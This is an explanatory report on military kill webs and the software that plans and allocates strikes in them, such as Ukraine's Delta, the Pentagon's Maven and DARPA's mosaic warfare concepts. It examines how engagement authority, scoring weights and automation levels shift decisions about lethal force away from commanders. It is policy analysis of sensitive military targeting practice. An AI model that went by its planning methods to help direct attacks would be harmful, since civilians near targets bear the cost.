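# Human authority over software that plans and allocates attacks in kill webs

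## What is a kill web, and who has authority to fire in one?

A kill web is a military network in which commanders can combine many sensors, command posts and weapons in different ways to attack a target. A drone from one unit may find the target, a headquarters elsewhere may decide how to respond, and a gun or aircraft from a third unit may fire. Armed forces want these networks because they expect a strong opponent to destroy some of their aircraft and jam some of their radio links. A force that has several such combinations available for a target can still attack it after losing a few of them.

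A kill web needs orchestration software to collect sensor reports and show which weapons are available. More advanced versions also draft an engagement plan, which proposes how to match targets with weapons, timing and routes, for a commander to approve. The commander's share of the decision to use force then depends on who does what at each step of an attack.

### The kill chain

The kill web is based on an older idea, the kill chain, which is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The US military usually counts six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

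Suppose an enemy crew has hidden a truck-mounted missile launcher in a wood. A surveillance drone detects a vehicle under the trees (find). Analysts compare the image with others, conclude that the vehicle is a launcher and work out its exact position (fix). The drone stays overhead to follow the truck if it moves (track). Staff officers choose a weapon, check who and what else is nearby and ask a commander for approval (target). An aircraft drops a bomb (engage), and the drone films the site to show whether the launcher was destroyed (assess). If it survived, the process starts again. The commander's approval in the fourth step relies on the analysts having identified the vehicle correctly in the second.

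The phrase "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess" goes back to General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, who predicted in 1996 that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything that moves on the Earth's surface. Others later added "engage" and "assess", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

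The six steps describe what the military calls dynamic targeting, which covers targets found too late for the regular plan. Deliberate targeting covers those that staffs can schedule in advance. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a well-known dynamic case. At about 2 p.m. on April 7, 2003, someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighborhood. Commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and it had bombed the site by 3 p.m. Most of the hour passed before the aircraft turned, which is why people who want faster kill chains look first at the steps before a weapon is sent. The strike did not kill Hussein, and American soldiers captured him that December.

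### From chain to web

In the earliest kill chains, a single ship or aircraft carried everything from the radar to the missile. That arrangement needs no radio link that an enemy could cut, but the whole chain is lost if that ship or aircraft is destroyed.

In a web, several units or systems can carry out each step. A satellite, an infantryman or the radar of a passing fighter might find the launcher in the wood. If the enemy shoots down the aircraft that was going to bomb it, a rocket battery within range can take over, and a second headquarters can run the attack if the first loses contact. *Mosaic Warfare In Ukraine* describes this as a set of parallel paths from sensing to effect, which lets a force switch to another path when it loses part of one.

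The most ambitious version is mosaic warfare, a concept from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The name compares each unit to a tile that commanders can fit into many pictures. *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), a study that DARPA sponsored, proposes breaking up some large, expensive units into cheaper ones with one or two functions each. For example, a frigate and several unmanned vessels could replace a group of three destroyers. Commanders would recombine the units during the battle, so a drone might start the day as a sensor and end it as a decoy or a radio relay. This is partly meant to confuse the enemy, who would have trouble working out what the scattered small units are about to do together. Clark and colleagues would keep most traditional ships, aircraft and formations, which have the endurance that small units lack.

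O'Donoughue, McBirney and Persons, in *Distributed Kill Chains* (2021), a RAND study for DARPA, set out the agency's expected path in four stages.

| Stage | How the force assembles an attack | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed kill chain | Engineers link existing systems by hand | Static, slow to build, hard to scale |
| System of systems | Engineers prepare systems for several battle configurations | No new capabilities on the fly |
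| Adaptive kill web | Users pick a predefined web before the mission, with partial automation | A static "playbook" with a limited number of kill chains |
| Mosaic warfare | Users compose new webs during the campaign | Human decision-makers limit the scale |

O'Donoughue and colleagues could name an existing project for each of the first two stages but none for the others. People also use the terms more loosely than the table suggests, and many call both of the last two stages "kill webs".

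The final entry in the table, on human decision-makers, follows from the number of possible plans. Twenty sensors, five command posts and thirty weapons that can all exchange data allow 20 × 5 × 30 = 3,000 possible chains against one target. With several targets the count grows much faster, because the options for each target multiply those for the others. Assigning a different one of the thirty weapons to each of ten targets allows 30 × 29 × … × 21 plans, or about 109 trillion, without counting choices of timing or route. Most of these plans are useless because a weapon is out of range or wrong for the job, and experienced officers would never consider them. But the useful plans change every time a unit moves, runs out of ammunition or drops off the network.

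Clark and colleagues conclude that a staff using today's methods would struggle to manage such a force. Junior commanders would struggle more, because they have no planning staff of their own and may have to fight out of contact with headquarters. DARPA's answer was a decision aid, software that informs or recommends while a person decides. Its Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs (*ACK*) program is meant to help mission commanders choose sensors, weapons and support from any of the services, and reassign them as things change. The Air Force tried the technology from August 31 to September 4, 2020, in a demonstration with live aircraft, ships and air defense batteries, according to DARPA (2020).

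### Command, control and the power to order an attack

The phrase "command and control" covers two different things. Command is the lawful authority to decide what a force will do, together with responsibility for the outcome. Control is the work of getting the force to do it, by passing orders, following progress and making corrections. Commanders have always been able to leave much of the control to their staff. Mosaic warfare would leave much of it to machines, an arrangement called "human command and machine control".

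Engagement authority, the part of command that matters most in a kill web, is the power to order an attack on a target, delegated through the chain of command. In the United States that chain runs from the president and the secretary of defense to the commander of a joint force, and from there to subordinates. The joint force commander gives the officer who commands the air campaign the operational authority to do so. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, defines targeting as a command function that requires the commander's own oversight and involvement. It also endorses centralized command, distributed control and decentralized execution, so that airmen who lose contact with headquarters can act on what they know of the commander's intent. Commanders delegated authority in this way long before orchestration software existed, and one general was never expected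 to approve every shot.

Rules of engagement are orders that specify when, where, against whom and with what weapons forces may fire, and whose approval they need first. A local commander may be free to attack tanks on a front line but not near a city. US doctrine also requires attention from higher command for "sensitive" targets, where the likely harm to civilians or the political fallout crosses a threshold set at national level. US commanders at every level still keep the right to defend their own units.

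Several people share the work in the launcher example. The commander who holds engagement authority orders the strike or refuses it. A battle manager, the officer who directs sensors and weapons during the fight, finds an aircraft for the job and keeps it clear of other traffic, but can approve the attack only if the commander has delegated that power. The legal adviser (a judge advocate in US forces) interprets the law of war and the rules of engagement for the commander but does not give the order. The operator flies the aircraft and releases the bomb. Matching sensors and weapons to targets is mostly the battle manager's job, so battle managers get orchestration software first.

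A web makes it harder to keep track of who has authority to fire. On a destroyer, the captain commands the radar, the missiles and the sailors at the consoles, but in a web the best-placed weapon may belong to another unit or another service. Seeing a target on a shared screen doesn't give an officer authority to fire at it, and neither does having someone else's gun in range. Someone with authority over the gun must first have put it at that officer's disposal.

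Clark and colleagues would let command relationships follow communications, so that commanders control the forces they are in contact with. In their procedure, software identifies the units that a commander can currently reach, and the commander chooses which of them to make available for the task. They describe this change in command processes as perhaps the most disruptive part of the idea, and that seems right. If jamming cuts one link and opens another, the commander who may order a particular battery to fire could change during an afternoon.

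### In, on and out of the loop

People who argue about automated weapons usually describe the human role with three phrases. A person is *in the loop* if the system must wait for their approval before each action, *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while they watch and can stop it, and *out of the loop* if they have no practical chance to intervene. In the launcher example, an officer who must press a key before the bomb falls is in the loop. An officer who can cancel during a countdown is on the loop, provided the countdown is long enough to read the screen and react.

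Phrases like "in the loop" work best when applied to one step at a time. Software may search thousands of hours of video and mark vehicles without anyone checking each frame, while an officer still approves every strike. A human is then in the loop for the engage step but not for the find step. The phrases also don't indicate how good the approval is. An officer who must clear forty strikes in ten minutes counts as in the loop, just like one who has an hour to study a single strike.

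### Delta, a system in daily use

Ukraine already fights with a network of this kind. Its software, Delta, began in the mid-2010s as a digital map that the volunteer group Aerorozvidka made for soldiers in the Donbas. The defense ministry took it over in 2023 and had extended it to all levels of the forces by August 2025. Germany is set to become the first foreign country with access. Heins (2026) reports in *Germany first country to receive access to Ukraine's Delta combat system* that Germany may adapt the software but will not receive Ukrainian combat data.

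Delta's oldest function is a shared map that combines drone video, satellite images, radio intercepts and civilians' chatbot reports. By late 2024, soldiers were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects to it a month, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's long-running plan to link all its forces). Each entry includes information about its source, so users can contact the person who reported it. Recognition software called Avengers searches the video for enemy equipment.

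Delta also helps with deconfliction, which means keeping friendly forces out of each other's way. Drone crews enter their flights in an application called Mission Control, which helps them avoid friendly jamming and overlapping missions. Delta handles tasking too. The unit commander plans drone missions in Mission Control and passes them to the crews, according to Militarnyi's *DELTA Update Will Allow to Plan UAV Crews' Missions*. Another module, Target Hub, lets units build target lists and assign strikes on the map, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI war room just got real* (2025).

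*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a *New York Times* report from the eastern front, describes one attack. Software put a red frame around a Russian soldier running along a tree line on a video screen. A duty officer typed in the coordinates, and a marker appeared on the map for every nearby unit to see. Within minutes, three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, so the duty officer sent the location and the strike video to drone teams from two other units. This is a small kill web, because new shooters took over when the first one failed. It is also very manual, since the software flagged the soldier and shared the information, but a person logged the target and brought in the other units.

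Méheut and Konovalova do not report who authorized the attack. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that a strike with one small drone usually takes a crew of three to six, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

In the assess step, troops upload strike footage to Delta, and specialists at Brave1, a government defense technology program, check it. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) reports that the defense ministry counted 257,264 drone hits in October 2026, though a hit means only that the drone reached its target.

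Artillery now appears to respond much faster. One battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that the first rounds used to come at least 20 minutes after an enemy position was reported, and now come after three to five. This is one officer's estimate, but it is plausible because the system replaced a series of radio calls with a marker on a map.

At least in late 2024, Delta was not fully integrated with Kropyva, a rival program popular with Ukrainian artillery units. In January 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Mykhailo Fedorov signs order to launch Mission Control drone command and control* still described a Mission Control for artillery as the next step. The US Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, went further than this record when he told the Senate in May 2026 that Delta fully integrates every drone, sensor and shooting platform in a single network.

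Such software is also not yet running attacks by itself. Bondar and Mande expect the orchestration layer to "eventually" make autonomous decisions along the full kill chain, from detection to the choice and use of weapons. In August 2026, Ukrainian officials showed a more limited tool called SPECTR, an AI assistant that answers questions using data from Delta and other programs. Commanders were due to try it soon for planning attacks.

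## Which decisions pass to software when it composes an attack?

Delta mostly shares information and leaves people to choose the weapon, while American orchestration software does more of the choosing. A commander still gives the order, but by then the software may have identified possible targets, ranked them, matched each with a weapon and dropped most of the alternatives. Whoever set the rules it follows exercised some of the commander's authority in advance.

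The best-known American example is Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon runs on software from Palantir. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) propose similar but more ambitious software for the joint air tasking cycle, the 72-hour routine in which American staffs plan a day of air strikes. Their system did not exist when they wrote, but they describe what the staff does at each stage, which makes it easier to see which decisions would pass to software.

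### From intent to the order to fire

Suppose a commander wants to stop missile attacks on a port by tomorrow night, with little harm to civilians. The enemy has a radar, a command post, a fuel dump and a missile launcher hidden in a wood. The commander has five weapons in range.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco leave the first stage, setting the commander's intent, out of their proposal because it is mostly strategic planning. But a program that scores plans needs an intent such as "little harm to civilians" expressed as a number or a limit. The person who chooses that number or limit has a good deal of freedom, and may not be the commander.

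Next, targets must be nominated, which analysts used to do by watching video and comparing reports. Maven drew on 179 sources of data in 2024, and its image-recognition models put a yellow box around each possible target for an analyst to confirm. The analyst can reject a box but has little reason to look for a truck the models missed. Engineers set much of the rule for nominating targets when they choose the models' training data and the confidence threshold for flagging an object.

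The Air Force envisions a broader version of this step. It has divided command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. One of the 13, "perceive actionable entity", is whether an object should become a target. AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, describes it as working out which actions against the object are possible, permissible and desirable. Software can use ranges and fuel to judge which actions are possible, but which are permissible depends on the rules of engagement and the law, and which are desirable depends on the commander.

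Next the staff ranks the nominated targets. In the air tasking cycle this produces a prioritized list, which locks 36 hours before the aircraft fly. Staffs have mostly built it in Excel and PowerPoint, and the copies at different headquarters stop matching. An officer with an old copy might order an attack on something that a colleague has since moved to the no-strike list. A shared system would make that mistake less likely, and could reorder the targets whenever a new report came in. Its ranking rule should come from the commander's stated priorities. Commanders have long given priorities to software. A tutorial on the Army's AFATDS artillery system, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists the commander's criteria and priority of fire among the inputs.

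Planners also decide what kind of weapon each target needs, and how many, which the military calls weaponeering. The choice depends on the purpose of the attack, since closing a building for a week and destroying its contents may take different bombs. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can make this choice reliably. They would leave it to experienced people and have the software gather information on available weapons, aircraft and crews.

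Maven already helps users choose which available unit should carry out a strike. An algorithm proposes and ranks the candidates, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS does not report who decided how much each factor counts. The Air Force wants software to do more of this work. In a solicitation for software to "match effectors", posted on the procurement site BidNet Direct, it complains that current systems "still foist battle management decision-making on the humans". The software is to rank the units and weapons that could achieve a given effect. The Air Force tried such tools in one of its DASH experiments.

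The attacks must also be scheduled together, because an aircraft may need a tanker, an escort and a jamming aircraft at particular times, and these are often scarce. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software is ideally suited to this problem, because FedEx, UPS and Amazon solve a similar one every day. They estimate that a job that takes 12 to 18 hours might take only a few with software, including human review. But a delivery company mainly weighs cost against lateness, while the sequence of an air attack also determines which crews fly before the enemy radar is down. Whoever tells the software what to minimize therefore decides how much of the risk those crews carry.

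In a traditional briefing, officers present the plan and the commander can question them about it. With software, designers and users decide what the commander sees on the screen. Maven gives some of that choice back to the staff by letting users build their own displays. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the Air Force's list of decisions, imagines software working "behind the glass", mostly unseen by the battle manager, and offering options that counterbalance human biases. That might well improve the options, but the software would be applying somebody else's idea of bias where the battle manager couldn't see it.

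After a person approves a strike, Maven can pass the target and the fire order to an artillery unit automatically. A Palantir representative told the defense publisher Janes about a shorter path, in which a pilot need only confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. The pilot could refuse, but might know little about the process that sent the target to the cockpit.

Planning continues after approval, because trucks move and aircraft break down. Once the target list is locked, adding one target can force the staff to take aircraft and tankers from several others, and each of those changes leads to more. People can seldom work through all the changes in time. *Beyond Targeting* gives a first-hand account of General Tommy Franks's repeated frustration with the delay during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Software could trace the changes quickly and offer options.

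Someone must then decide which changes need fresh approval. If a rocket battery replaces the aircraft that was going to bomb the launcher, the aim is the same, but the blast, the timing and the danger to a nearby farm may all differ. Under a loose rule, software could replace the commander's approved engagement plan with one that nobody has approved. Clark and colleagues suggest that commanders may approve plans more quickly in a mosaic force because the plans are easier to modify afterwards. If so, their approval also covers less of the attack that is eventually carried out.

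### Human command with machine control

In their mosaic warfare study for the think tank CSBA, Clark and colleagues give the fullest account of how a commander might delegate these decisions and stay in command. In their procedure, the commander works out an overall approach, then enters the tasks into a computer with an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness. The task orders also set priorities, timing and acceptable risk.

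The software then requests bids from the units that the commander has made available, much as a ride-hailing app searches for a driver. Each bid reflects factors such as the unit's distance from the target, speed, condition and chance of success. The software combines the bids into kill chains, tests them in simulation and proposes one or more plans. The commander picks a plan, or changes the tasks and runs the software again. Human staffs would send out the resulting orders at first, and the software might do so later.

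Clark and colleagues argue that this division of work uses people for flexibility and creative insight and machines for speed and scale. They contrast it with a system that would decide what tasks to do, write its own orders and approve its own plan. The Air Force divides the work similarly. According to Brown in *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, machines may take on decision-making roles in some areas while people make the final decisions, especially those that involve moral questions.

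On this account, the officer in the port example is still in command, having chosen to stop the missile attacks, released the five weapons and picked a plan. But the account requires a clear division between command and control. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, point out that almost all Western doctrine mentions the two together, and that the historian Martin van Creveld treats control as part of command. They also quote the Marine Corps' main doctrine, which holds that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation". If there is a school beside the fuel dump, the choice of weapon and hour may determine whether children die, and it would be strange to call that choice a technical detail even though it looks like a matter of control.

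Clark and colleagues tested their model in three wargames set around 2035. A simplified program stood in for the control software and offered each planning team three plans a turn. Players quickly accepted the program and regarded its plans as "85 percent solutions" that needed only some tuning. They issued orders sooner than a rival team that planned by hand. Players using the program could change the estimate of the enemy, the priority of each task, the preference for manned or unmanned units and the amount of surveillance. Seeing the plans change in response helped them trust the program.

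Commanders could not write their own plans. A commander who disliked all three of the program's plans had to alter the task orders and run the program again. Clark and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because it stopped commanders from falling back on predictable habits. Each plan came with a "figure of merit", a single number that combined the force's effectiveness with how well the plan met the commander's criteria. Teams focused on this number when choosing a plan, although it was not a true measure of what the force could do. Players mostly accepted the proposed forces and tactics without much analysis, though some asked for a detailed account of how a proposed force would operate, which the program could not produce.

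The games are weak evidence about how real commanders would behave. The program lacked the modeling of a real control system, it represented each unit extremely simply and the enemy followed a script, so players had little to analyze. The ban on writing plans is more informative because the designers chose it. An officer who can only reject and rerun must search for settings that make the software propose the attack the officer has in mind, and may not find them. Under this model, humans still decide the aim, the forces and the tolerance for risk, but they decide the means only if the commander can also edit the plan.

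### How one weight changes the weapon

The settings matter because software has to compare things that have no common unit, such as minutes and injured civilians. A simple way to do it is to give each weapon a score:

Score = kill probability − 0.01 × minutes − *w* × civilian harm index

The kill probability is the chance of destroying the target, and the minutes are the wait until the weapon arrives. The harm index is zero if planners expect no harm to civilians and rises with the harm they expect. The 0.01 gives a minute's delay the same weight as one percentage point of kill probability, and *w* sets how much civilian harm counts. Real software would use more factors but would still have to weigh them against each other. Suppose the commander could use either of two weapons against the launcher in the wood, which is near a farm.

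| | Kill probability | Minutes | Harm index | Score at *w* = 0.05 | Score at *w* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon X | 0.7 | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weapon Y | 0.9 | 5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The software recommends Y at the lower weight and X at the higher one. The recommendation changes at *w* = 0.175, where 0.85 − 2*w* equals 0.50. At that value, one point on the harm index counts as much as 17.5 minutes of delay.

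Nothing about the launcher, the weapons or the farm differs between the last two columns. The person who set *w* decided whether a faster and surer kill was worth the danger to the people on the farm. That is a command judgment, even if an engineer at a contractor made it a year earlier by leaving a default value in place. (Whether the attack would be lawful is a further question, which a good score does not answer.)

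Changing the other weight, the penalty for delay, can have the same effect by accident. Suppose the commander has set *w* at 0.2, so the software recommends X. Worried that the launcher will drive off, the commander doubles the penalty for delay to 0.02. X's score falls to 0.30 and Y's to 0.40, so the software now recommends Y, the weapon that endangers the farm. The commander has made the software more tolerant of civilian harm without changing *w*.

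A fixed limit would prevent that. If the commander rules out any weapon with a harm index above 1, Y is excluded whatever the weights are. The program could also leave the two unranked. In its solicitation for matching software, the Air Force asks for a partially ordered set, in which some options may have no rank relative to each other. X is better on civilian harm and Y is better on speed and kill probability, so the screen could show both and let an officer choose. But that takes time, and the Air Force wants the software in large part to save time.

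### The plans nobody sees

Scoring also determines which plans the commander doesn't see. With five weapons and four targets, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 ways to assign a different weapon to each target. If the software shows only three of these plans, the other 117 are left out of the commander's choice.

Many of the 117 plans left off the screen may be bad, but the three shown can be nearly identical. Weapon Y attacks the launcher in only 24 of the 120 plans, but if that pairing scores well, all three top plans may include it. The commander then has a choice about the radar and the fuel dump but none about the farm.

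All 120 plans attack all four targets, because the task required it. If the commander may leave any of the targets alone, the number of plans rises to 501, of which 381 leave out at least one target. In a briefing, somebody might ask whether the fuel dump beside the school needs to be hit at all, but software told to attack four targets will not offer the option of attacking three unless someone has included it.

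Human staffs were narrowing commanders' choices to a short list long before software could. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting course guide, the commander's decision comes in the fourth of six phases, after the staff has developed the targets and analyzed the available capabilities. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, describe Army planning as a series of deliberate filters and argue that software could do the filtering better. They cite research showing that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. Few commanders would want to read 120 plans, and one who tried would probably choose worse than one given three good, distinct plans.

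### Checks in a staff and in a formula

Bryan Clark, lead author of the mosaic study, still sees a difference between the two kinds of filter. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, that conventional planning involves many people with a wide range of expertise, which builds in checks and balances. AI may consider the same factors, but Clark thinks it is almost impossible to understand how it reaches a decision.

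On a military staff, an intelligence officer may distrust a report's source, a weapons specialist may know that the blast will reach a road, and a lawyer may ask about a nearby school. Any of them can hold up the plan. If one program does all of that work from one set of data, a single error can pass through every step because no one with a reason to doubt it reviews the work.

It is hard to say how much checking is lost when a staff shrinks. Using Maven, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Most of the 2,000 were probably not there to raise objections. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in 2026 that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. But some of that gathering also served as a check, because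 a person who copies coordinates from one system to another may notice an error, though they may also introduce one.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list the loss of cross-checking as one risk of their own proposal, because officers may assume the software has already done it. Something like this may have happened in the war with Iran. US Central Command apparently failed to validate target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Defense One (2026) concludes that targets were arriving faster than anyone could check them against another agency's data. Simonetti and Tripodi also worry that senior leaders with direct access to fast technology may bypass their staffs' advice altogether.

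Large staffs make terrible mistakes as well. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the 1999 NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2015 American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Software also has one advantage over officers, because people can examine a written weight much more easily than an officer's private sense of how much a farm matters.

U.S. Army staffs already have experience with written weights. They often compare plans in a matrix, ranking each plan on several criteria and weighting the criteria by importance. The plan with the lowest total wins. In one example in the journal Army Chemical Review, two plans tie at 18 when the most important criterion has a weight of 6, and the staff recommends plan A, which ranks better on that criterion. With a weight of 5, plan A totals 17 and plan B totals 16, so the staff recommends B. The article warns commanders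 not to rely on the result alone, because the inputs are largely subjective. The Army's instructions for choosing weights, published in *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), were faulty, and the service was able to correct them in April 2016 because the method was written down.

The same would be true of *w* if the commander could see it and had the power to change it. But inspecting the weights would not be enough, because the score also depends on the numbers they are applied to. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot easily trace the predictions of machine-learning models back to the input data, and they want the software to explain its plans. Suppose the commander reads *w* = 0.1 and agrees with it. Weapon Y then scores 0.65 and weapon X scores 0.50, so the software recommends Y. If Y's real kill probability is 0.7, not the 0.9 the software used, Y should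 score 0.45, and the software has recommended the wrong weapon by the commander's own standard.

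## When does a decision aid become an autonomous function?

When the software recommended weapon Y against the launcher, an officer still had to order the strike. Suppose the unit changes one setting so that the software sends the fire order itself unless the officer objects. The data, the weights and the screen stay the same, but few people would still call the program a decision aid.

Whether a system is labelled a decision aid or an autonomous weapon has practical consequences. Treaty law requires many states to review new weapons for legality. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison written for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, points out that this duty clearly covers autonomous weapons but may not cover decision aids. Companies have a stake in the label too. Noah Tan's *The Pentagon’s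 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) mentions a February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which was partly about using Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

People draw the line in three main ways. The first, which can be called the approval test, treats software as a decision aid as long as a person must approve each attack. An inspector can usually tell from the design whether the weapon waits for a command. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), a formal model of how people and machines share a task, defines the distinction exactly. In that model, a person in or on the loop can overrule the software, and the two arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the officer has left the screen, an in-the-loop system holds fire,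 while an on-the-loop system shoots. But the approval test doesn't distinguish careful approval from nominal approval, which a person gives without the time, information or freedom to judge.

Under the function test, whether a system is autonomous depends on who selects the target and who engages it. The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (the Directive), takes this approach and defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the US definitions depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A crude device can therefore count as autonomous, while a program that plans a thousand strikes does not if someone approves each one.

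The word "select" is ambiguous when software proposes the launcher and an officer presses "approve", because either could be said to have selected it. The US definition mostly avoids this problem, since pressing the button is an intervention regardless of which of them selected the launcher. The test can also apply to a single step, so a decision aid may contain autonomous functions, such as sorting vehicles into trucks and launchers without a human check.

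Under the judgment test, approval counts only if the person has enough information, time, alternatives and freedom to refuse. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, gives an example of missing information. A man firing a rifle may look hostile until someone looks around and sees the wolf hunting his goats, which is his real target. An officer may also lack freedom to refuse, for instance if approving takes one keystroke and refusing requires a written explanation to a superior. This test comes closest to what people care about, but it is hard to put into a rule because the same program could pass or fail depending on the officer, the hour and the number of other targets waiting.

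### Ten levels of automation

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, the source of many later graded definitions. It uses a ten-level scale developed from earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
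| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the program determines that it should |
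| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Parasuraman and colleagues applied such levels separately to four stages of a task: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system for hunting launchers might search video with nobody watching, suggest one weapon for each launcher and leave the attack entirely to a pilot. It would be highly automated in its analysis, at level 4 in its choice of weapon and at level 1 in the attack, so no single level would describe the whole system.

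Sharkey adapted this kind of scale to weapons and reduced it to five levels. At the first, which Sharkey considers ideal, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, the person chooses from a program's list of targets. At the third, the program selects the target and the person must approve it. At the fourth, the program selects the target and the person has only a limited time to veto it. At the fifth, the program attacks with nobody involved. Only the first level requires the person to deliberate, so an officer at the second or third could choose or approve a target either carefully or carelessly.

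Neither scale settles where a decision aid becomes an autonomous function. The approval test would put the line between levels 5 and 6 of the longer scale, where the computer stops waiting for approval. The judgment test doesn't match any fixed point on that scale, since an officer may be badly rushed at level 5 but not at level 6. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) treats autonomy as a spectrum and says there is still no agreed benchmark for calling a weapon fully autonomous.

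### Executing a decision or informing one

Blanchard and Bruun begin their comparison of autonomous weapons and decision aids by dividing targeting into four phases: setting goals, choosing targets and means, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. An autonomous weapon works only in the mission phase. Decision aids can contribute to all four, though Blanchard and Bruun think their use in setting goals is still mostly an aspiration.

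In their terms, an autonomous weapon *executes* a targeting decision that people made earlier in general form, for example by programming in which types of vehicle to attack. A decision aid *facilitates* a decision that a person then makes about a particular target.

Autonomous weapons and decision aids share many technical weaknesses. Both can rely on poor data, fail in surroundings they were not designed for and produce results that nobody can explain. But an autonomous weapon that mistakes a farm truck for a launcher will attack the truck unless something stops it, whereas a decision aid that makes the same mistake causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Safeguards for an autonomous weapon therefore include limits on target types, area and duration, and a way to switch it off, while those for a decision aid depend on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore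 it.

That difference disappears if users stop challenging the software's recommendations. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias (the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy warrants) could leave an operator passively approving recommendations, which would make the decision aid a de facto autonomous weapon. The change can also be deliberate. In their example, the American Patriot air defense system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target itself.

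They therefore want policymakers to look beyond the product to the conditions of its use, such as what the software is connected to, who may authorize what, and how cluttered or changeable the surroundings are. Linking the software directly to a weapon removes a pause in which somebody might have noticed the mistake about the farm truck.

Blanchard and Bruun see three options for governments. The first is to add decision aids to the existing international talks on autonomous weapons, which would bring in a decade of expertise. But those talks cover weapons whether or not they use AI, so they could miss problems specific to AI, and decision aids might have too many uses for the talks to handle. The second is to start a separate process, which would have room for those uses but would take time to set up and could produce contradictory rules. The third is to leave decision aids to general talks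 on military AI, which would be flexible but would probably yield only broad principles.

Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the comparison justifies any of these options and that the choice is political. They recommend that states consider a dedicated process, apply what they have learned about autonomous weapons and commission research on the new issues. Their conclusion is cautious, given that one setting can move a system between categories in their analysis. If governments write two sets of rules, both will need to cover who may change that setting.

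### Should orchestration software count as a weapon?

Bondar and Mande take a firmer position in their July 2026 paper for CSIS. They want the Directive's new definition of an autonomous weapon system to cover any agent that can select and engage targets by itself once activated, whether it is built into a munition or is the software directing one. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the Directive within 90 days and a review every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update by early December.

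They argue that this follows the logic of the existing definition, which already depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. People applying the definition still think of a drone or a missile. Suppose a hundred cheap drones fly only to coordinates they receive, and software chooses the coordinates and launches the drones without anyone's approval. The combined system selects and engages targets without an operator, but an inspector who examines only a drone will find very little autonomy because the software makes those decisions.

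Bondar and Mande also draw on the memorandum, which treats AI as a stack of layers, assigns accountability at every level of command and requires AI systems to be controllable. A definition that covered only the drone would leave out the layer where the decision to strike is made.

That seems right, and it is close to existing usage. According to *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), NATO's glossary already defines a weapon system as including equipment and services related to the weapon.

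Bondar and Mande add that the Directive would then cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which is a much larger class than their definition describes. Programs that rank targets or schedule tankers can lead to a kill, but they don't select and engage targets without an operator. If the Pentagon put all such tools through procedures meant for autonomous weapons, staffs might wait months for ordinary planning software, or they might learn to treat the procedures as a formality, even for weapons that need them.

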